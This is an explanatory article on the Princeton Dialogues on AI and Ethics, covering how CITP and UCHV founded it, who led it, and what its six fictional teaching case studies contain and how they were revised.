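# The Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics: origins, organizers and funding

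## How two Princeton centers started the project and what it was for

The Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics (the Dialogues) was a research and teaching project at Princeton University on the moral and political questions that artificial intelligence raises. The Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) and the University Center for Human Values (UCHV) ran it together. It began in fall 2017 with a closed workshop for philosophers, political theorists and machine learning specialists, and later held conferences and more workshops. Its main product was a set of case studies for teaching, which were fictional stories about AI systems with discussion questions. The project released six of them, according to its *Case Studies*.

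### The two centers

CITP studies how digital technology interacts with government, markets and social life. Princeton's engineering and applied science school shares the center with its public and international affairs school, according to Princeton Engineering's *Center for Information Technology Policy*. The computer scientist Ed Felten directed it when the Dialogues began. In an interview for Princeton University's *Harnessing technology to address challenges facing society* (2019), Felten said that comparable centers had grown out of law schools, as at Harvard and Yale, or out of technical fields, as at Stanford. He did not think any of them put as much computer science into policy work as CITP did. The speaker list for CITP's AI launch in October 2017 supports his view, since four of the five speakers were computer scientists, though directors tend to see their own centers this way.

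UCHV is older and comes from the humanities. Princeton set it up in 1990, with support from the alumnus Laurance S. Rockefeller, to encourage inquiry into ethical issues in private and public life. Princeton Weekly Bulletin's *Center values exchange of ideas on ethical issues* (2006) reports that the center had eight core faculty members, seven of them with joint appointments in other departments, and 45 faculty associates. Each year it picked about seven visiting fellows from more than 120 applicants, and faculty and fellows presented unfinished work at its seminars. The director at the time, Stephen Macedo, named political theory, ethics and public institutions as its core interests. The faculty and fellows in the article worked mostly in philosophy, politics, classics, law and economics. None was a computer scientist, and CITP could fill roughly that gap a decade later.

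In *AI Initiative Partners with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy*, Hwang wrote in August 2018 on behalf of a fund that had decided to pay for further cases. He credited CITP with expertise in technology, engineering, public policy and the social sciences, and UCHV with deep knowledge of ethics and political theory. But the staffing didn't follow this division strictly, since UCHV supported the position of Ben Zevenbergen, a lawyer who worked at CITP, according to a CITP notice for a lunch talk. His biography in the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics' *Steering Committee* describes his task as helping to set up a collaboration between the two centers, with the Dialogues as one of its "fruits". The centers apparently had something broader in mind than a single project.

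### From a closed workshop to a public announcement

Felten came back to Princeton in early 2017 from the White House, where he had led the Obama administration's work on AI policy. In an April interview, Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he said he expected to do more work on AI and named accountability, fairness and the effect on jobs as his subjects. He also wanted more dialogue between technical people and policy makers. He did not mention UCHV or moral philosophy.

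Six months later the two centers held their first meeting on the subject, a "UCHV/CITP Workshop on Ethics and AI" on October 6, 2017, which is the earliest entry in the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics' *Recent Events*. Attendance was by invitation, and the participants worked through several cases that illustrated common ethical dilemmas in AI. Felten later recalled that watching these experts share ideas was "like nothing I'd seen before" (Sharlach 2019, *Princeton collaboration brings new insights to the ethics of artificial intelligence*). Because Felten was an organizer and Sharlach wrote for the university's engineering communications office, the remark is better evidence of enthusiasm than of what the workshop accomplished.

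The name seems to have come later. CITP (2018), on its page for a public conference that March, dated the launch of "a joint initiative on AI and Ethics" to fall 2017. The lunch talk notice has nearly the same sentence, with "Ethics and AI" in place of "AI and Ethics". Neither uses the word "Dialogues". The two centers announced the project under that title in a blog post, CITP's *Princeton Dialogues of AI and Ethics*, which also released the first four cases. (The headline has "of" where the text has "on".)

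The announcement post shows no date, but it went up in May 2018, after May 1. It is at the top of *Archives for May 2018* (2018) on Freedom to Tinker, the blog that CITP ran. The archive lists the newest posts first, and further down is a post on affiliate marketing whose authors consulted companies' terms of service on May 1. Sharlach also gives May 2018 for the release of the first cases. The date May 27 appears at the top of the archive, but it is probably the site's running date and not the post's, so the exact day is unknown.

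For anyone who wants a single starting date, then, October 6, 2017 is the best candidate. The public announcement followed about seven months later.

### CITP's other AI initiative

On October 19, 2017, thirteen days after the first workshop, CITP launched a separate initiative on artificial intelligence, machine learning and public policy. It is easy to confuse with the Dialogues because both started that month, involved some of the same people and were called initiatives. According to CITP (2017), the new program's topics included fair and governable uses of AI, the economy and jobs, free expression and human rights, the diversity of the AI workforce, and security and privacy. At the launch, Nick Feamster spoke on free expression, Olga Russakovsky on workforce diversity and Arvind Narayanan on fairness. Chloé Bakalar, a political theorist who would later lead the Dialogues' case studies,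 spoke on ethics. The same speakers, with Felten, were to appear at the National Press Club in Washington on December 8, according to a notice on Freedom to Tinker (2017).

In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly soon after CITP announced the initiative, Felten gave two examples of what it would study. One was his own project to forecast which types of jobs automation would affect, and when, by looking more closely at what AI systems can do. The other was work by Narayanan and collaborators on how AI models of language pick up bias from the way people use words. Felten also said that societies have long held officials to account through transparency rules, due process and administrative law, but have no comparable mechanisms for algorithms. He wanted government to help build them, and engineers to feel an obligation to make their systems resistant to bias.

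Most of this work is empirical or legal, and much of it can be done without deciding what fairness is. The Dialogues put such questions at the center. Their event list includes a December 5, 2017 talk by Narayanan on bias in machine learning, with Desmond Jagmohan, a political theorist in the politics department, as discussant. The policy initiative also covered this subject, but the Dialogues had a political theorist respond to the computer scientist.

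The policy initiative belonged to CITP and treated ethics as one area among several. CITP's *Artificial Intelligence* lists seven, including ethics, free expression, safety and economic impacts. The Dialogues belonged to both centers and dealt with ethics and political theory throughout. It is less clear whether CITP regarded one as formally part of the other. In its May 2018 post, CITP placed the Dialogues within "a wider effort at Princeton University" on AI, politics and philosophy, but did not identify that effort as the policy initiative. It therefore seems safer to treat the two as related but separate projects.

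### What the project was meant to do

The most frequently stated aim was to develop "intellectual reasoning tools" to help practitioners and policy makers think through the ethics of their technical and legislative decisions. The argument was that some ethical framework underlies these decisions whether or not anyone has examined it. CITP did not define the phrase, but came closest when it hoped the case studies would give engineers, managers, lawyers and policy makers a common set of such tools, for use in university departments and corporate training. In practice, the tools seem to have been the case studies and the habits of argument people learn by discussing them well.

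The phrase had already appeared on the March 2018 conference page, as "intellectual and reasoning tools", and *Deepening Understanding*, from the University Center for Human Values' annual review for 2019–20, repeats the May 2018 sentence almost word for word. The conference page also mentioned setting "some parameters" for the further development of AI, in keeping with human values and with what engineers can feasibly build, but this aim was later dropped. It would have committed the project to saying something about how AI ought to be made, whereas the May announcement offered help with reasoning and left the conclusions to readers.

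The second aim of the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics was to provide a meeting place. On its website, the project listed public conferences, invitation-only workshops and outreach as ways to do this, and thanked people from academia, industry and government for their time. By January 2019 the project had a third, much larger aim. Sharlach reported that it would broaden its resources and teaching tools with the goal of building "a new field of research and practice".

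### The reasoning behind the aims

The case for the project starts with how widely people already used AI. The announcement mentions medical diagnosis, criminal sentencing, online content moderation and the management of public resources. The design of such systems reflects somebody's philosophical preferences, and once a system is widely used, its design may shape other people's values. Individual engineers make many of the design choices, but engineers, academics and policy makers had few chances to discuss the consequences together systematically. The project's workshops and tools were meant to address this.

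Felten illustrated the point about engineers with criminal justice. If a court uses software to score how likely a defendant is to miss trial, whoever sets the score above which the software recommends detention also decides how many people who would have turned up will wait in jail. That seemingly technical setting weighs liberty against the smooth running of the courts. Melissa Lane, the professor of politics who directed UCHV, told Sharlach that philosophers have always known of different ways to view fairness but "haven't always been pressed to work out the implications" of choosing one and turning it into an algorithm. On this view, engineers have to pick a definition of fairness without knowing the arguments about it, and the philosophers who know those arguments have never had to pick. Lane added that AI can affect lives faster and on a larger scale than many earlier inventions, with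 too little accountability. Felten insisted that ethics is "a body of knowledge" that engineers could learn from instead of improvising.

The weakest step in the argument is the factual claim that these groups seldom met, for which the centers offered no survey or count. Felten's surprise at the first workshop supports the claim a little, since he had organized public workshops on AI for the White House, but it is one person's impression.

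According to the announcement, critics also ask whether individual engineers and owners of AI should take responsibility for where the technology goes, or whether central policies should steer growth and incentives. If incentives mostly determine where AI goes, an engineer with excellent reasoning tools may see a problem clearly but lack the power to fix it. Including policy makers in the project's audience partly addresses this. Lane also said that the project was conscious of society-wide questions such as monopoly power and government regulation. Bakalar, one of the people closest to the case studies, shared the critics' doubt at least in part. Her biography on the project's website describes research that challenges the "AI ethics" framing itself and argues for a political theory of AI that focuses more on institutions and their incentives.

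### A later account, and how to check the aims

In April 2026 Bakalar, by then AI ethics lead at OpenAI, spoke at Swarthmore College. *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2026), a report of the event in the student newspaper, the Swarthmore Phoenix, names her as a co-founder of the Dialogues and says the goal was to "create a pipeline between industry and academia". That sounds narrower than the purpose given eight years earlier. The report adds that she and other scholars dealt directly with technology companies about the effects of their products.

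This version leaves out government and the reasoning tools. Contact with companies was probably a working purpose from the start, which the formal statements included in a broader one. The oldest description of the project, on the March 2018 conference page, is closer to the 2026 version than the official announcement is. There, the joint initiative brings together Princeton faculty and "proprietors of AI technologies and others working in the field", and policy makers come in only as future users of the tools. Hindsight may still have shaped the 2026 version, since Bakalar has worked for AI companies since 2019, and some details may have been lost because a student reporter was condensing a discussion of more than three hours.

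All of these statements describe what the organizers intended, and most date from a time when there was little to report. Some can still be checked against results. The promise of case studies is the easiest to check, particularly because the project's website listed three more, beyond the first six, for spring 2019. The goal of providing a meeting place can also be checked, since the workshops have dates, but it would take lists of participants to show that people from industry and government came. Syllabuses and training programs would show whether the cases were used in courses or corporate training. Evidence of the pipeline could include people who moved between Princeton and companies, or products that changed after a workshop. Bakalar's move to Meta in 2019 would be a weak example because, according to the Phoenix, Meta approached her after she had joined the faculty at Temple University.

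The two most ambitious aims are much harder to assess. CITP set no measure of whether the reasoning tools guided anyone's decisions, and an engineer or a legislator would have to say that they did. The other aim, "a new field of research and practice", is even vaguer. The organizers did not say what would mark the field's arrival, such as journals, teaching posts or a profession with its own standards. Sharlach's article acknowledges that other universities had similar efforts under way by then, so even if a field did form, it would be hard to say how much of it Princeton had built.

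## Who led the project and who wrote the cases

The committee page of the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics lists six steering committee members: Ed Felten, Melissa Lane, Chloé Bakalar, Ben Zevenbergen, Annette Zimmermann and Ashley Gorham. They may never have all served at the same time. Lane's biography describes 2018–19 as the current academic year, while Gorham's describes it as a past one, so the project seems to have added people without revising the older entries.

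### The two directors

Felten and Lane headed the project as directors of the two centers. Felten's background was in computer security. In 1995 two of his graduate students found exploitable flaws in web browsers and the Java programming language, and the paper they wrote with him launched his career in the field. He later published weaknesses in specific commercial products, and some of the companies threatened to sue him. According to CITP, those threats helped move him from security into policy. He founded CITP, became the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission in 2011, and was deputy US chief technology officer in the Obama White House from 2015 to 2017.

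Lane is a political theorist who writes on ancient Greek thought, particularly Plato. She also helped convene the Climate Futures Initiative, which UCHV co-sponsored with Princeton's environmental institute, so she already had experience pairing her center with scientists. Her time was limited, though. Lane's *About Melissa Lane* dates her Carlyle Lectures at Oxford to Hilary Term 2018 (January to March), when the Dialogues was preparing its second workshop and its first public conference. Much of the daily work probably fell to people below the two directors.

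### Bakalar and Zevenbergen

Bakalar was the project lead for the case studies and other teaching materials, which were to include a glossary of technical terms and a curriculum. She also worked on conferences, workshops and contacts with other universities. She is a political and legal philosopher with some training in empirical social science, and her main research was on how everyday talk affects citizens in a democracy. After a postdoc at Princeton, she became a senior research specialist at CITP. In 2018 she became an assistant professor at Temple University and stayed at CITP as a visiting collaborator.

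Bendert Zevenbergen had practiced technology law in Amsterdam and advised a politician in the European Parliament on internet policy. He was finishing a doctorate at Oxford on the research ethics of technical projects that use unsuspecting internet users as data subjects. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he had also worked with computer scientists and network engineers on ethical guidelines for research on networked systems. This experience was useful preparation for his task of helping two very different centers work together.

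The pair also gave the lunch talk at CITP that introduced a sample of the cases, and in February 2019 they discussed "a human values approach to AI design and deployment" on the podcast DataTalk (2019).

### How the centers shared their staff

As one example of the partnership, UCHV supported Zevenbergen's post at CITP, though CITP did not specify whether UCHV paid his whole salary.

Zimmermann and Gorham held joint appointments at the two centers as postdoctoral research associates in Values and Public Policy, an existing fellowship. *Supporting Research*, from Princeton's University Center for Human Values, describes the fellowship as a joint endeavor with the university's school of public and international affairs, for scholars trained in moral philosophy, political theory and related areas. CITP belongs partly to that school, so it was a natural second center for a fellow who worked on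 technology. Bakalar had held the same fellowship earlier, with the policy half of her appointment at a center for the study of democratic politics.

In effect, UCHV lent philosophers and political theorists to a technology center. There is little sign that the center lent people to UCHV. Felten was the only computer scientist on the steering committee, and his post was not at UCHV.

It is harder to tell how much time the two postdocs spent on the Dialogues. Both wrote accounts of 2019–20 for UCHV's annual review. Gorham revised an article on the hacktivist collective Anonymous, submitted a book manuscript on hacktivism, advised undergraduates on their theses and worked with CITP's internet policy clinic. She presented her research at both centers in February 2020. Zimmermann taught a seminar on AI ethics for doctoral students, did research with computer scientists, commented on proposed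 AI legislation and organized a workshop. Neither account mentions the Dialogues by name. The accounts are only a paragraph each, and some of this work served the project's purposes, but running the Dialogues was evidently not the main part of either job.

### Chattopadhyay and the affiliates

Princeton University's *People* page includes a seventh name, Tithi Chattopadhyay, who is not on the steering committee page. It gives only names and email addresses, not roles. On a page for an event in 2022–23, CITP introduces her as its executive director, in charge of strategic planning, operations and staffing, research collaborations, fundraising and new initiatives. She is an economist and broadband expert who had been broadband director for the state of Wisconsin. She most likely handled the administrative side of the Dialogues for CITP, but this is an inference, and her title may have been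 different when the project began.

The project also had eight affiliates, according to Princeton University's *Affiliates*:

- Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies who was writing *Race After Technology*, a book on machine bias and discriminatory design
- Susan Brison, a Dartmouth philosopher who works on free speech
- Andrew Guess, a political scientist who studies misinformation
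- Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who studies privacy and how companies collect personal data
- Jasmine Peled, a recent Princeton graduate in computer science and philosophy
- Philip Pettit, a philosopher who works on political theory and on how groups can act as agents
- Olga Russakovsky, a computer vision researcher and co-founder of AI4ALL, a foundation that works to make the field more diverse
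- Peter Singer, the bioethicist and author of *Animal Liberation*

The list of eight affiliates does not show how much each person contributed, because its entries are general academic biographies that don't describe any work for the Dialogues. An affiliate might have helped write a case, attended one workshop or only lent a name. Narayanan did give a talk in the project's series in December 2017. Peled's work at Princeton came closest to the project's teaching aims, since she had studied how undergraduate computer science courses could better include ethics.

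### Who founded it

According to a photo caption in Sharlach's January 2019 article, Felten and Lane "created" the Dialogues. Seven years after that article, The Swarthmore Phoenix named Bakalar as a co-founder.

The student newspaper's claim also appears, in nearly the same words, in a staff profile by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (*Chloé Bakalar*), a speaker biography from Health Evolution (*Chloé Bakalar, PhD*), and Princeton University's notice for a talk she gave in September 2025 (*Doing Good Well*). Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so these organizations probably reprinted a single account, probably Bakalar's own. Still, CITP published it on its own website and was in a good position to know whether it was true.

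These biographies place the founding during Bakalar's postdoc, which may be slightly off. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) dates the postdoc to 2015–2017, and the first workshop met in October 2017. She had probably moved to her research job at CITP by then, so the founding would fall within her postdoc only if planning began several months before the workshop. The project's own website described her only as "with" the Dialogues "since its founding in 2017".

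The two versions are compatible. A co-founder has fellow founders, and a caption under a photograph of two directors can't be expected to name every founder. Only Felten and Lane could commit their centers' names and appointments to a joint project, but Bakalar seems to have helped build it from the start. It is reasonable to call the directors the founders and Bakalar a co-founder, as long as "co-founder" does not suggest that she started it alone or had the directors' authority.

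Zevenbergen has a similar claim to having led the project, because his job was to set up the collaboration, but he does not seem to have pressed it. His biography for a later talk at CITP mentions three years at Princeton with both centers but not the Dialogues.

### Who wrote the cases

Sharlach's article also contains the clearest statement on authorship. Sharlach reports that Bakalar and Zevenbergen "played key roles in coordinating and authoring the case studies", with input from workshop participants. This wording allows for other writers, and the article does not specify how the two divided the work.

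The case studies do not name their writers. Princeton University's *Automated Healthcare App* (2018), *Optimizing Schools* (2018) and *Hiring by Machine* (2018) have no byline, only a paragraph that presents them as "the product of a research collaboration" between UCHV and CITP. Princeton University's *Case Study PDFs*, the download page for all six cases, also credits the two centers. The cases carry a license that lets anyone reuse them with attribution. A teacher can comply by crediting the centers, but would have to know about the 2019 article to credit the writers.

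The healthcare case also overlaps with Bakalar's and Zevenbergen's research. It concerns a diabetes app with a discussion forum, whose developers use "automated content moderation algorithms", or ACMAs, to decide which posts users see first. They later retrain these to favor whatever users generally accept. Bakalar was working at the time on a paper about ACMAs, using the same abbreviation, in which she argued that systems favoring "like-able" content harm democracy. The developers also test treatments on users without telling them, which is close to the subject of Zevenbergen's doctorate. These overlaps fit Sharlach's account well but don't prove it, since workshop participants could have suggested the same topics.

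Authorship of the last two cases is less certain. Sharlach summarizes only the four cases from May 2018, and the sentence about authorship may refer just to those. Bakalar led the project, so she is the most likely main author of the last two as well. Gorham was almost certainly not an author, because she was still at New York University in 2018–19. Zimmermann's postdoc began in 2018, probably too late for the first four cases but in time to comment on the last two.

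### Doubts about "AI ethics" from inside the project

Two members of the steering committee were developing arguments against reading the project's name too simply. According to her biography for the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics, Bakalar objects to the label "AI ethics". She argues that the debates under that label are not purely about AI, because a system's social, economic and political setting also matters, or purely about ethics, because many of them involve political and economic problems that better moral reasoning will not remove. She therefore focuses on institutions and their incentives. In a separate paper, she asked when a technology becomes "necessary" to the protection of citizens' basic rights, so that it might count as a public good.

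Zimmermann's research project, "The Algorithmic Is Political", started from the fact that new technologies spread risk and uncertainty unevenly. If a biased or opaque system makes more mistakes about some groups than others, those groups bear more of the risk. Zimmermann studied how this affects democratic values such as equality and justice. Engineers may be able to reduce the errors, but deciding how to distribute the remaining ones is a political question.

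Zimmermann later took the argument further, asking whether a given field should use AI at all, in a Boston Review essay, "Stop Building Bad AI", and in a conversation about it with the magazine's editor, published as *The algorithmic is political*. Zimmermann criticizes, among other things, the "learned helplessness" that comes from treating AI development as inevitable. In November 2021, Princeton Engineering's *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused* introduced a podcast interview with Zimmermann on the same theme.

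The cases meet this challenge only partly. *Optimizing Schools* asks who should decide whether a school adopts AI, and the healthcare case asks whether its developers should have experimented on users at all. In *Hiring by Machine*, a company's software rejects a strong applicant who uses a wheelchair, because it has learned to associate a history of playing sports with success at the firm. When the board looks for a remedy, the engineers can build more diversity into their models, or the company can reconsider whether it wants such a uniform workforce. The story does not offer a return to human screening, although the applicant had demanded a human in the loop. A class could still raise the possibility, and a good teacher would probably make sure it did.

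### Where they went

Bakalar joined Facebook's Responsible AI team in May 2019, according to Health Evolution, and became chief ethicist of the company, now Meta. The Swarthmore Phoenix also dates the chief ethicist title to 2019, but reports that the company first approached her about a new position as AI ethicist, so the senior title may have come later. She kept her post at Temple until 2024. By September 23, 2025, she had "recently joined" OpenAI's technical staff. Princeton University's notice still has "from Meta" next to her name, which suggests that the move was very recent.

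At Meta she worked on an engineering team because she thought she could achieve more alongside the people who made the technical decisions. She told the Swarthmore audience that she shared the engineers' interests and incentives there. This is in slight tension with her earlier research. If institutional incentives drive the outcomes, an ethicist who shares the engineers' incentives gains influence but may lose some of the distance needed to criticize them. She did not claim to have solved that problem. In the same discussion she described an industry in which each company hurries because another might get there first, and she doubted that Congress would impose limits.

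Zevenbergen went to Google, where he was a "Responsible Innovation Ethics & Policy Advisor" by 2023, according to Princeton University. He helped to develop the Moral Imagination Workshop, a method for teaching technical teams to use ethical ideas in their work. In his experience, engineers were usually willing to discuss ethics but lacked a shared vocabulary, knowledge of the relevant frameworks, and a time and place to do it. The Dialogues had started from a very similar view of the problem, although the method grew out of many workshops with Google's teams. He had left the company by October 2025, when Berkeley Lab's *From Lab to Lifeworld* (2025) announced a talk by him and described him as an "advisor and researcher".

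Both postdocs stayed in academia. Zimmermann left Princeton in 2020 for a permanent lectureship at the University of York and also held a fellowship in technology and human rights at Harvard until 2023. Zimmermann then took a post in philosophy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to the university's *Annette Zimmermann*, and was also a visitor at the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute for the digital society, from October 2025 to June 2026, according to the institute's *Dr. Annette Zimmermann*. Gorham is now an assistant professor of government at Hamilton College in New York State. The college's *Ashley Gorham* lists a fall 2026 course on the politics of Silicon Valley and a book, *Epic Fail*, on what hacktivists reveal about the flaws of democracy.

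Felten stepped down as director of CITP around mid-2019. He was still director on April 26 of that year, when Princeton University published an interview with him. The sociologist Matthew Salganik was already interim director when CITP reappointed him for two years from July 2020, according to the center's announcement, *Matthew Salganik Reappointed as Director of CITP*. *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy* (Rouse, 2023) describes Salganik's whole term as three years, which puts its start in 2019. Felten retired from Princeton on July 1, 2021, to run a blockchain company, Offchain Labs, and continue on a federal privacy oversight board. Narayanan, one of the project's affiliates, became director of CITP in July 2023.

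Lane stayed much longer. She directed UCHV until 2024, apart from a year of research leave in 2020–21 that Rutgers University's *Melissa Lane* mentions.

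## How the case studies were made and what they contain

The case studies grew out of the October 2017 workshop and a second, one-day workshop on March 9, 2018, both by invitation only. CITP (2018) listed the second as an internal workshop of the two centers. Participants at both discussed real situations in which AI had raised ethical problems, according to CITP. Bakalar and Zevenbergen, who did much of the writing, turned the material into fiction. Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics thanks workshop participants and people who contributed comments, so some of them probably read drafts. The first four cases were ready about two months after the second workshop.

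At least one case was already fictional in October 2017, when Zevenbergen presented a "fictional case, abstracted from a real scenario" at a conference of internet researchers in Tartu, Estonia (Cath, Zimmer and colleagues, 2018, *Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) Roundtable Summary*). He also described CITP's method, which was to take a case, work out its engineering ethics problems, apply political theory, and use the result to suggest policy and regulation. The published cases leave out the last step and end with questions for the reader.

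Zevenbergen's story about a liberal arts college in the Baltics is clearly an early version of Case 3, which is set in a Pittsburgh high school. In both, a school with a high dropout rate applies machine learning to data it already holds, including ID card records, food purchases and Wi-Fi use. The algorithm predicts dropouts with 93 percent accuracy at the college and 92 percent at the high school. Students in both stories learn about the system late and lose trust in the people running the school.

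The system's purpose changed, however. The college wanted to climb the rankings, so it rewarded teachers for turning B students into A students but not for helping those who were failing. It also removed facilities, such as a snack bar, whose use was not associated with top grades. Its algorithm could even predict which students would get a criminal record. The Pittsburgh school wants to keep students from dropping out and tells teachers to give more attention to those who struggle. Its system no longer predicts criminal records. These changes make the school much harder to condemn, probably deliberately, since a class would have less to argue about if the school neglected its weakest students. A trace of the older story may remain in the published case, where critics complain that the system mainly serves the school's ranking, although the principal never names that as a goal.

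### The five principles

Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics' *Case Study Methodology* sets out five principles: empirical foundations, broad accessibility, interactiveness, multiple viewpoints, and depth over brevity.

"Empirical foundations" means that the stories start from AI technologies that already exist, which was supposed to keep the writers from sensationalizing. The systems are therefore ordinary, such as a program that sorts résumés, but the events can still be invented. Sharlach makes the stronger claim that the first cases are based on real-world situations. Zevenbergen's talk supports this for the school case, although the original school is anonymous.

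The case studies explain technical ideas from ethics, law and engineering for readers from other fields. The healthcare case begins with how people with type 2 diabetes calculate their insulin, before introducing any AI. The hiring case covers American disability law and "contextual integrity", the theory that privacy depends on whether the use of personal information fits the expectations people had when they shared it.

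Short discussion questions interrupt the story in each case study, and longer ones, grouped by theme, follow at the end. Because some questions come mid-story, readers of the hiring case discuss what a company might lose by hiring only for efficiency before they meet the applicant the software rejected.

The fourth principle, multiple viewpoints, shapes the plots most. The project wanted readers to look for the circumstances and incentives behind a conflict instead of "bad actors". So the developers in these stories usually mean well and build something that mostly works. Then someone is harmed or objects to the method, critics raise three numbered ethical objections, and the developers or their company respond.

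Each case is 5 to 10 pages long because it covers several overlapping dilemmas. The project recommended the cases mainly for settings where people can read them before the discussion.

### Case 1: the diabetes app

In the first case, researchers at a university hospital build an app called Charlie for people with type 2 diabetes. It reads blood glucose through a smartwatch and calculates an insulin dose, which the patient still injects. It also has a forum where patients can discuss research and support one another. The hospital's ethics board approves a clinical trial, in which Charlie's users have lower blood glucose and better mental health than a control group and follow their treatment more closely. But racial minorities benefit less than white users, which is a serious failure because the developers had set out to reduce inequality in diabetes care. The forum also turns hostile and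 splits into echo chambers.

The developers form a "Benevolence Team", which starts using more representative data and has Charlie predict which users are least likely to follow its advice. The team has noticed that people who read certain articles, such as those denying that obesity is a risk factor, test their blood less often. It therefore floods high-risk users with information linking diabetes to lifestyle and shows them less about disagreements among scientists. It also changes the forum's algorithms to favor generally accepted content and personalize what each user sees.

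The last change is an experiment on some of the users that uses a design called a "multi-armed bandit". The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds wants to play the best one, but can only find it by spending money on the others. With each pull, the gambler either exploits what they already know or explores to learn more.

The same problem arises with treatments. Suppose treatment A has helped 14 of 20 similar patients and treatment B has helped 2 of 4. The success rates so far are 70 and 50 percent, so a doctor thinking only of the next patient would choose A. But four patients are too few to rule out that B is better. A simple bandit rule picks the treatment with the best record 90 percent of the time and picks at random the other 10 percent. With two treatments, about 5 percent of patients would get B. As results come in,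 the estimates improve, and if B turns out to be better, most later patients will get it. The case study does not specify which rule Charlie uses, but it makes clear that the researchers deliberately give some users advice that looks worse for them on present evidence so that others can have better advice later.

The new version works. Health improves, especially among minority and at-risk users, and activity on the forum booms. Nobody has told the users exactly what changed, though, and when the team publishes its methods, they object on three grounds:

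- Paternalism: the team steered people toward certain beliefs and behavior for their own good, when they should have been free to weigh all the information and choose for themselves, even badly.
- Individual liberty against social welfare: patients who may have received the worse advice feel that the team used them as a means to other people's health.
- Consent and transparency: users had not explicitly agreed to any of this, and they want to know how the algorithms profile them and decide who gets the worse advice.

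The developers reply that users liked the personalized advice and that it improved their health, so withholding it would have been wrong. They see little value in opening up the algorithms, which they cannot fully interpret themselves. They also argue that the experiments put nobody at real risk, because every treatment was already standard, and that the fine print of the original release forms gave the team wide latitude.

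These replies vary in strength. The health gains matter, particularly because they went to the people the first version had served worst. The appeal to popularity is weaker, because users approved of the app before they knew how it worked. The reply about transparency addresses only part of the complaint, because the team could have told people about the experiment without being able to explain every calculation. The defense of the bandit design also has a problem, because there is something to learn from the experiment only if some standard treatments work better than others for a given patient. In that case somebody gets a worse one, and the dispute is about whether that person should have had a say.

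The writers leave the question open. They ask readers to compare Charlie with a human doctor, whom patients trust without knowing how the doctor's brain works, and to consider whether the same experiments would seem worse if the developers wanted profit. They also question the developers' use of words like "compliance" and "at-risk", which can make patients sound like problems to solve. They don't say how much anyone's health improved or how many people got the worse advice, so readers must argue about the principle without being able to weigh the actual harms and benefits.

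### The other five cases

Case 2, *Dynamic Sound Identification* (Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics, 2018), is about Epimetheus, an app that identifies voices and other sounds. During tests for a possible buyer, it labels a transgender woman as male and links to videos from before her transition. More training data barely helps, so the engineers remove gender labels, which some critics regard as erasing transgender people. The case study lists the issues as rights, representational harms (damage to how people are seen), neutrality, and responsibility for later uses of a technology.

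In Case 3, *Optimizing Schools*, a Pittsburgh school gives a data company years of student records without telling families, and its graduation rate then rises from 55 to 85 percent. Some teachers doubt that the software caused the improvement, and a math teacher argues that the software is just ordinary statistics with a fancier name. Princeton University lists the themes as privacy, autonomy, consequentialism (whether good ends justify the means) and rhetoric.

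In Case 4, *Law Enforcement Chatbots*, a federal agency and university researchers build a chatbot to catch online identity thieves. The bot may encourage people to commit crimes and may operate across national borders, as Sharlach explains. The case raises issues of automation, research ethics and sovereignty.

In Case 5, *Hiring by Machine*, a veterans' company rejects a wheelchair user because its software has learned to look for a history of playing sports. The engineers thought they had avoided this kind of bias because many of the veterans in their training data also used wheelchairs. But most of those veterans had played sports earlier in life, and the applicant never had. The themes include fairness, diversity, contextual integrity, conflicts between values that a company cannot satisfy all at once, and the skills people lose when they hand a task to a machine.

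In Case 6, *Public Sector Data Analytics*, a once-prosperous city hires consultants to reduce crime with algorithms. Princeton University lists the case's issues as democracy, secrecy, inequality, fallibility and determinism.

The license on all this material, Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, lets teachers adapt the cases as well as copy them.

### When the cases came out

The project released Cases 1 to 4 in May 2018. Case 5 probably followed by that fall, because its earliest known version is in the website's upload folder for October 2018. The folder is imperfect evidence, since it also holds copies of Cases 2 and 3, which came out in May. Case 6 presumably appeared between May 2018 and early 2019, because the website already offered six cases when it announced three more for spring 2019.

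The writers kept revising the case studies. In the October version of Case 5, the rejected applicant is Hermann, a student in Berlin, who demands an explanation under the European Union's data protection law. That version includes a discussion question on how far the law should bind American companies. A version in the December 2018 folder replaces Hermann with Hara, from Athens, Georgia, and drops European law from the plot. It adds an objection that judgment by a machine is dehumanizing, because a person who turns down a worthy applicant may at least feel regret.

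The legal argument also changed. In the earlier version, Hermann's friend, a pre-law student, believes she can show that the software broke American discrimination law even if nobody intended it to. In the later version, the company's lawyers think they can show that it did not. The revision was not quite complete, since the Princeton University version still has a passage in which Hara has both US and international law on her side. A teacher who uses the case should probably treat the legal question as open.

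The three cases planned for spring 2019 almost certainly never came out. In July 2026, Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics still described them as scheduled for that spring and offered only six cases. The project did not explain why, but Bakalar's move to Facebook in May 2019 may have contributed.

### Why fiction?

When Tim Hwang announced the AI Initiative's support for new cases in August 2018, he praised case studies that draw on the real world because they reveal quandaries that are "real - rather than hypothetical". The four cases already published were all fictional. They partly fit his description because the project started from real technologies, though readers cannot tell which parts of the cases happened.

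Hwang also gave what may be the best argument for making the case studies fictional. He wrote that institutions are often reluctant to disclose their problems with AI. A company that would never publish an account of its failed hiring software might discuss it in a closed workshop if the public version were about a different company. The project itself did not give this reason. In its methodology, it defends the stories' realism and many viewpoints but does not directly explain why they had to be fictional.

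Using fiction has the clear benefit of letting the case studies show many viewpoints. In the hiring case, readers follow the human resources staff, the engineers, the applicant and the board, and learn what the company's lawyers think of its legal position. Few real companies would share all of that with outsiders. Fiction also lets the writers remove easy answers, for example by giving the Pittsburgh school a better motive than the Baltic college had.

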